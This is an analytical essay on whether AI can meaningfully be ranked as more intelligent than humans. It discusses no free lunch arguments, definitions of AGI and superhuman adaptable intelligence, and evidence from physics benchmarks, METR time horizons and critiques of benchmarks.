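Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI as a goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. SAI is measured by how fast the system learns new skills. The system doesn't need to have all the skills at once, which is how the definition is supposed to avoid the problem of finite energy.

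They consider Chollet's definition the closest to their own, but refuse to call such a system general and don't want to measure progress against people. They see promising routes to SAI in self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, and in world models, which predict the results of actions.

Defining intelligence by adaptation instead of performance doesn't avoid the no free lunch theorems, since they cover learning too. SAI avoids them only by limiting the tasks to those that humans can do or find useful. The same limit would protect the definitions of AGI that the paper rejects from the same objection. SAI also covers more than AGI as Hassabis defines it, because it includes everything humans can do and more, so he would presumably call a system with SAI general.

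Measuring how fast systems learn also requires choosing how to weight tasks, because one system may be faster at learning to fold proteins and another at learning to fold laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues say that tasks should be weighted by utility, but they leave utility undefined and consider the choice of definition largely separate from their argument, although that choice is most of the problem in ranking agents. Speed is also ambiguous, because the system that needs the fewest examples may need the most time or energy.

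### The argument in 2017

Chollet used the no free lunch theorem in a similar way in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which argued against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. He wrote that general intelligence does not exist and that humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days.

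Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls it "not a promising sign" when someone cites the no free lunch theorem to claim anything useful about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky himself objects that the theorem treats all sequences as equally likely, whereas the real world is orderly. In an orderly world, some predictors succeed in more environments than others.

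He illustrates this with coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. Laplace's rule of succession learns how often heads comes up. A person can also spot a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The table shows roughly how many bits each would lose per toss in the long run, along with a predictor that always says 50 percent (lower is better, and the person is an idealized one):

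| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 73% | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Person | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Laplace's rule dominates both fixed rules here, and the person dominates Laplace's rule. Learning adds little loss. Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses about 4 bits more than the rule that always assigns heads a 50 percent chance. Over 1,000 tosses of the coin with 7 percent heads, it loses about 630 bits less than that rule.

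A person dominates Laplace's rule only if we exclude environments that punish people for seeing patterns, such as a sequence that repeats until they are confident and then stops. In its reply, MIRI accepts that such worlds are possible and that human intelligence would fail in them, but points out that nobody lives in one. MIRI calls the ordering informal and limits it to environments that the real world is likely to produce. This is a very plausible claim about how much different environments should count. However, it supports ranking a person above Laplace's rule far more securely than it could support ranking two people, or a person and a language model, whose strengths differ.

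Yudkowsky responds to the octopus example by noting that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. He grants that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be too specialized to operate an octopus's body. But he expects people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly airplanes.

### Does the argument prove too much?

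A common reply to all arguments of this kind is that they would also rule out human intelligence. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so if it showed that no machine can be good at a wide range of tasks, it would show the same about people. But people can drive, cook, tell jokes and learn algebra, so the theorem can't rule out a machine with the same range or a wider one.

This reply defeats both the argument that the theorem prevents AI from matching people and the part of Chollet's 2017 essay that relies on the theorem. If human engineers can improve AI despite being specialized, an AI with the same kind of specialization could too. Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body and a culture, which the reply doesn't address.

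In a 2022 interview, the neuroscientist Blake Richards said that an AI literally good at anything is mathematically impossible, and that a true jack of all trades would be mediocre at everything. The first claim is correct, and humans are not a counterexample, because they aren't good at everything either. The second isn't quite right, because if answers are either right or wrong, every learner does very well on some functions and very badly on just as many others. Richards recognized that the theorem covers bizarre tasks that nobody cares about, but he doubted that an AI could be truly general even at economically valuable work. The theorem doesn't apply to that narrower claim, so he would need evidence about trade-offs between real tasks to support it.

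LeCun and his coauthors say outright that human intelligence isn't general, so this consequence of their argument doesn't refute them. LeCun still expects machines to equal human intelligence. The better objection is that nothing else is general by their standard either.

The reply to the argument from finite energy works only up to the human level. A single brain can learn everything a person can do, so those tasks can't interfere with each other too badly at that level of skill. But this doesn't show that one system could beat every specialist at everything. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises a similar worry. It treats the theorems themselves as uninteresting, but suggests that the blind spots of people, institutions and people with computers might share one cause, which is that extending intelligence to new domains is very hard. Human abilities are no evidence against this,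 because the question is how much harder extending intelligence gets beyond the human level.

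## Claims that an AI is more intelligent than humans

Somebody who calls an AI more intelligent than humans could mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may not support the others:

| What the claim means | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is better at every ability | Scores for both on a complete list of abilities | A single ability at which people do better |
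| The AI has a higher average under stated weights | Scores in common units and a reason for the weights | A lower average, or better reasons for weights that reverse the order |
| The AI is higher on a common statistical scale | The same tests for both, with the same relation between test and scale | Tests that disagree widely about where the AI belongs relative to people |
| The AI outdoes people at the tasks that matter for some purpose | Results on those tasks under realistic conditions | Worse results, or a necessary task that nobody tested |

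A claim about an AI's ability for a particular purpose doesn't require a general ranking of agents, because the purpose determines which tasks count. A company can find out whether an AI checks its accounts better than its accountants do without deciding how much accounting matters compared with music. Likewise, a bank can assess whether an AI could break into its computers without knowing how well the AI understands poetry.

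### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems. Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing the conditions in one of their own recent calculations. One problem was to take a published result about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and calculate the corresponding number in four dimensions. A physicist who had worked on the original needed about a day for it. The agents got no hints, but they could search the web and run programs, usually for up to eight hours per problem.

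GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models with downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Each agent had only one run, so a gap of three problems doesn't mean much. But GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that any of the others solved, so it dominates them on this test and ranks first however the problems are weighted.

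GPT-6 Astra doesn't dominate the specialists. The problem it missed asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the person who set the problem already knew the equation. However, several more of the model's answers at first seemed wrong, until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions.

No group of people took the whole test, so the comparison with humans is based on estimates. Chandra and colleagues think that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighboring fields would need considerably longer. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

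This is strong evidence that AI can outdo people at well-defined calculations in physics. It is much weaker evidence that AI can outdo them at physics research, which also involves finding questions worth asking and turning them into calculations. Chandra and colleagues haven't measured how well agents choose problems, but in their experience agents have poor taste in them and don't readily switch to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck.

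Models score lower on other physics tests. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 43 problems that also change the conditions of known results. Without outside help, the models solved between 19 and 74 percent. The two tests use different problems, and TheoPhysEval checks only the final answer, while PHYRD grades each part of a problem against a list of criteria. The models often left out steps of the argument in PHYRD.

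### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, usually defines a model's time horizon as how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

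A time horizon of eight hours doesn't by itself show that a model is as good as a person at eight-hour tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) explains in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR's original analysis measures a task's length by the average time of the people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. If four out of ten people finish a task, in eight hours on average, it counts as an eight-hour task, and a model that succeeds half the time is more reliable than the people were. If all ten finish in eight hours, the same model has the same horizon but is much less reliable than people.

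The horizons also depend on which people AI is compared with. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error the size of the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how it compares with people.

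The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A single scale for humans and AI works best if the same tasks are hard for both, and these results suggest that this is only roughly true.

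### Work that is hard to check

AI companies also measure how well their models do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an increase from 13 to 35 percent. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

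The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If they delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of checks from 20 to 60 percent, the average success rate would rise from 36 to 57 percent without any improvement in the agents. Changing the mix of delegated tasks affects the average in the same way as changing the weights given to the tasks.

A researcher who failed at 54 percent of such tasks would probably not keep the job. But agents can try again cheaply. If three attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 84 percent of the time. This only helps if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, and that is easy for a program with good automatic tests but hard for a research plan. (In practice, an agent that fails once is also likely to fail again for the same reason.)

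In November 2026, METR added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at math and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

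Part of the gap comes from grading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that time horizons at an 80 percent success rate based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of these ratios depends on how Naam converts one measure into another, but their direction agrees with METR's observation.

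These results refute the claim that AI is better than people at every ability. People still seem to be ahead at some kinds of judgment, and none of the tests covers physical work such as repairing a roof. The lead in judgment may not last. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead in ideas.

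### Which humans, with what help

GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of an average adult, who would probably solve none of the 50 physics problems. It is about as accurate as the best specialist for each problem, and much cheaper. The test doesn't measure the work of a physics department, which can choose its own problems, argue about them for months and drop the unpromising ones.

How well people perform also depends on their tools, the most important of which is now AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. So if a test lets people use AI, the human baseline rises as AI improves.

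An AI could therefore be better than unaided people and still worse than a person who uses the same AI. An employer deciding whether to replace staff needs to compare the AI with people who use it. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in a hypothetical trade for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that agents are worth a lot to a team, but not that the agents could work without the remaining 60 percent.

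The cost of using humans instead can also decide the comparison. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, enough to pay for about a thousand physics problems at GPT-6 Astra's average cost. No team of experts could compete on price if the work consists of such problems, but even a cheap agent could be a waste of money if the work mostly requires judgment.

### An ability profile and its weights

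Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI with people ability by ability in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from the hierarchical model of human intelligence that grew out of Carroll's work. Each ability counts for 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
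| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Math | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero for storing memories reflects a weakness in continual learning. A new employee remembers last week's mistakes, while a model with fixed parameters has to rely on notes or whatever fits in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 could still be badly impaired without long-term memory. The list leaves out physical skills.

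Weighting all ten abilities equally is simple, but hardly anyone needs them all equally. Someone who needed only reading, writing and math would already have given GPT-5 full marks in 2025.

The profile also can't show that an AI is more intelligent than people, because the scale stops at 10, which is the educated adult's score. GPT-5 gets the same math score as the adult even if it is much better at math.

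Without a ceiling, the weights decide. Suppose people score 100 on two groups of abilities, one for calculation and knowledge and the other for judgment and memory. An AI scores 150 on the first group and 40 on the second. It has a lead of 50 and a deficit of 60, so people have the higher average if judgment and memory get more than 50/(50 + 60), or about 45 percent, of the weight. The same calculation for stronger AIs gives:

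| AI's score for calculation and knowledge | AI's score for judgment and memory | People rank first if judgment and memory get more than |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40 | 45% of the weight |
| 300 | 40 | 77% |
| 150 | 80 | 71% |
| 300 | 80 | 91% |
| 300 | 100 | No weighting puts people first |

Doubling the AI's score on abilities where it is already ahead shrinks the range of weights that favor people, but no improvement on those abilities can eliminate the range. To eliminate it, the AI has to catch up on the abilities where it is behind. If it does, no weighting of the abilities on the list favors people.

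Scores above 100 can mislead, though. If 300 means that the AI calculates three times as fast, a pocket calculator might score a million and outrank everyone under almost any weighting.

### Is AGI undefined?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, how to score the results, and what resources the system may use. He thinks "human-level" doesn't help because people differ too much in ability, education and access to tools. Like LeCun, he also thinks that human abilities suit a narrow range of tasks.

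His own definition has nine conditions. The one for breadth requires an agent to reach a set score on all but a small share δ of the tasks, with each task weighted by its probability. Other conditions cover learning, robustness and whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail.

Majumdar proves that whether an agent meets the definition can depend on the probabilities used as weights.

He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the probabilities can remove AGI, which would be more worrying. The proof works like this:

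1. Take any task that the agent fails.
2. Give that task a share η of the probability and reduce all the others in proportion.
3. The agent now fails on at least η of the tasks, so it no longer meets the condition for breadth if η is larger than δ.

But step 3 requires a change larger than δ, which isn't arbitrarily small. If the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, the proof has to shift more than 5 percent of the probability. An agent that already fails on 2 percent of tasks can lose its status through a smaller shift, of about 3.1 percent, but only an agent exactly at the limit could lose it through an arbitrarily small one.

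Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar gap. It assumes that some disturbance makes the agent do worse on a nonzero share of tasks, and concludes that the agent isn't robust. But his definition allows a robust agent to do worse on a share δ of tasks, so the conclusion follows only if δ is zero.

Comparisons between agents can be quite stable when the weights on tasks change. Suppose an AI's weighted average score is 80 out of 100 and people's is 60. Moving 1 percent of the weight from one task to another changes the difference by at most 2 points, and only if the AI wins the first task by 100 points and loses the second by 100. The AI stays ahead until at least 10 percent of the weight has moved, but a lead of 1 point could disappear after a shift of half a percent.

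Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester can run the agent on every task. If the list is too long for that, the tester can use a random sample. If the agent succeeds on all 300 tasks in a sample, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on no more than 1 percent of the full list.

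Majumdar's argument is a good reason to ask anyone who predicts AGI by a certain year which test they mean. It hardly affects the claim that GPT-6 Astra can solve 98 percent of a set of physics problems for less than $3 each, since that claim already specifies the tasks, the scoring and the cost. A vague term can also have clear cases. A man with no hair is bald, even though people disagree about how little hair makes a man bald.

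### Do benchmarks measure intelligence at all?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that AGI is impossible. They think human minds and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can describe only partially. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude it can't reproduce what such systems do.

The technical part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns *ergodicity*. Loosely, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In their example, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves a player with 90 percent of the original amount, so almost every player loses about 5 percent a round in the long run.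 Machine learning needs new data to come from the same source as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life isn't ergodic and never provides such data, so success in training doesn't guarantee success in the future.

Landgrebe and Smith also collect evidence against benchmarks. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed in a well-known software test, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. The best models scored more than 70 percent on that test but at first only about 23 percent on a later one that includes private code. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the new tasks were also harder. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

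Some of this evidence instead suggests that models' scores are too low, because many of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports broken evaluations in physics too, and finds that models score close to the maximum on the leading benchmarks after experts regrade them. The mistakes in the specialists' solutions in TheoPhysEval would also have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score if nobody had checked those solutions.

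Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, but they make a testable prediction that machines will fail on tasks that developers keep out of the training data and continually renew. The unpublished physics problems are evidence against this, but they aren't conclusive. Most are variations on published work, and some specialists had used AI to solve them, so some information could have leaked. Open problems in mathematics are better evidence, because they have no known solutions to leak. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved several, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

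The argument from ergodicity makes it hard to explain why people succeed. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". Brains couldn't do this if the future had nothing in common with the past, and if it has enough in common for brains, it's unclear why no machine could use the same regularities. They answer that nobody can build an adequate model of a brain. But an AI doesn't need to model a brain to outdo it, as chess programs show.

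A simple program can handle some non-ergodic processes. In the gamble, a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round gains about 0.6 percent a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems lack the regularity of this example, and many do. How much regularity remains has to be determined case by case. Weather forecasters, for instance, find enough to make useful forecasts.

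Their objection is strongest when success on short, fixed tasks is treated as evidence about long projects, whose goals and conditions change along the way. OpenAI's agents failed about 65 percent of the research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and many projects last for years.
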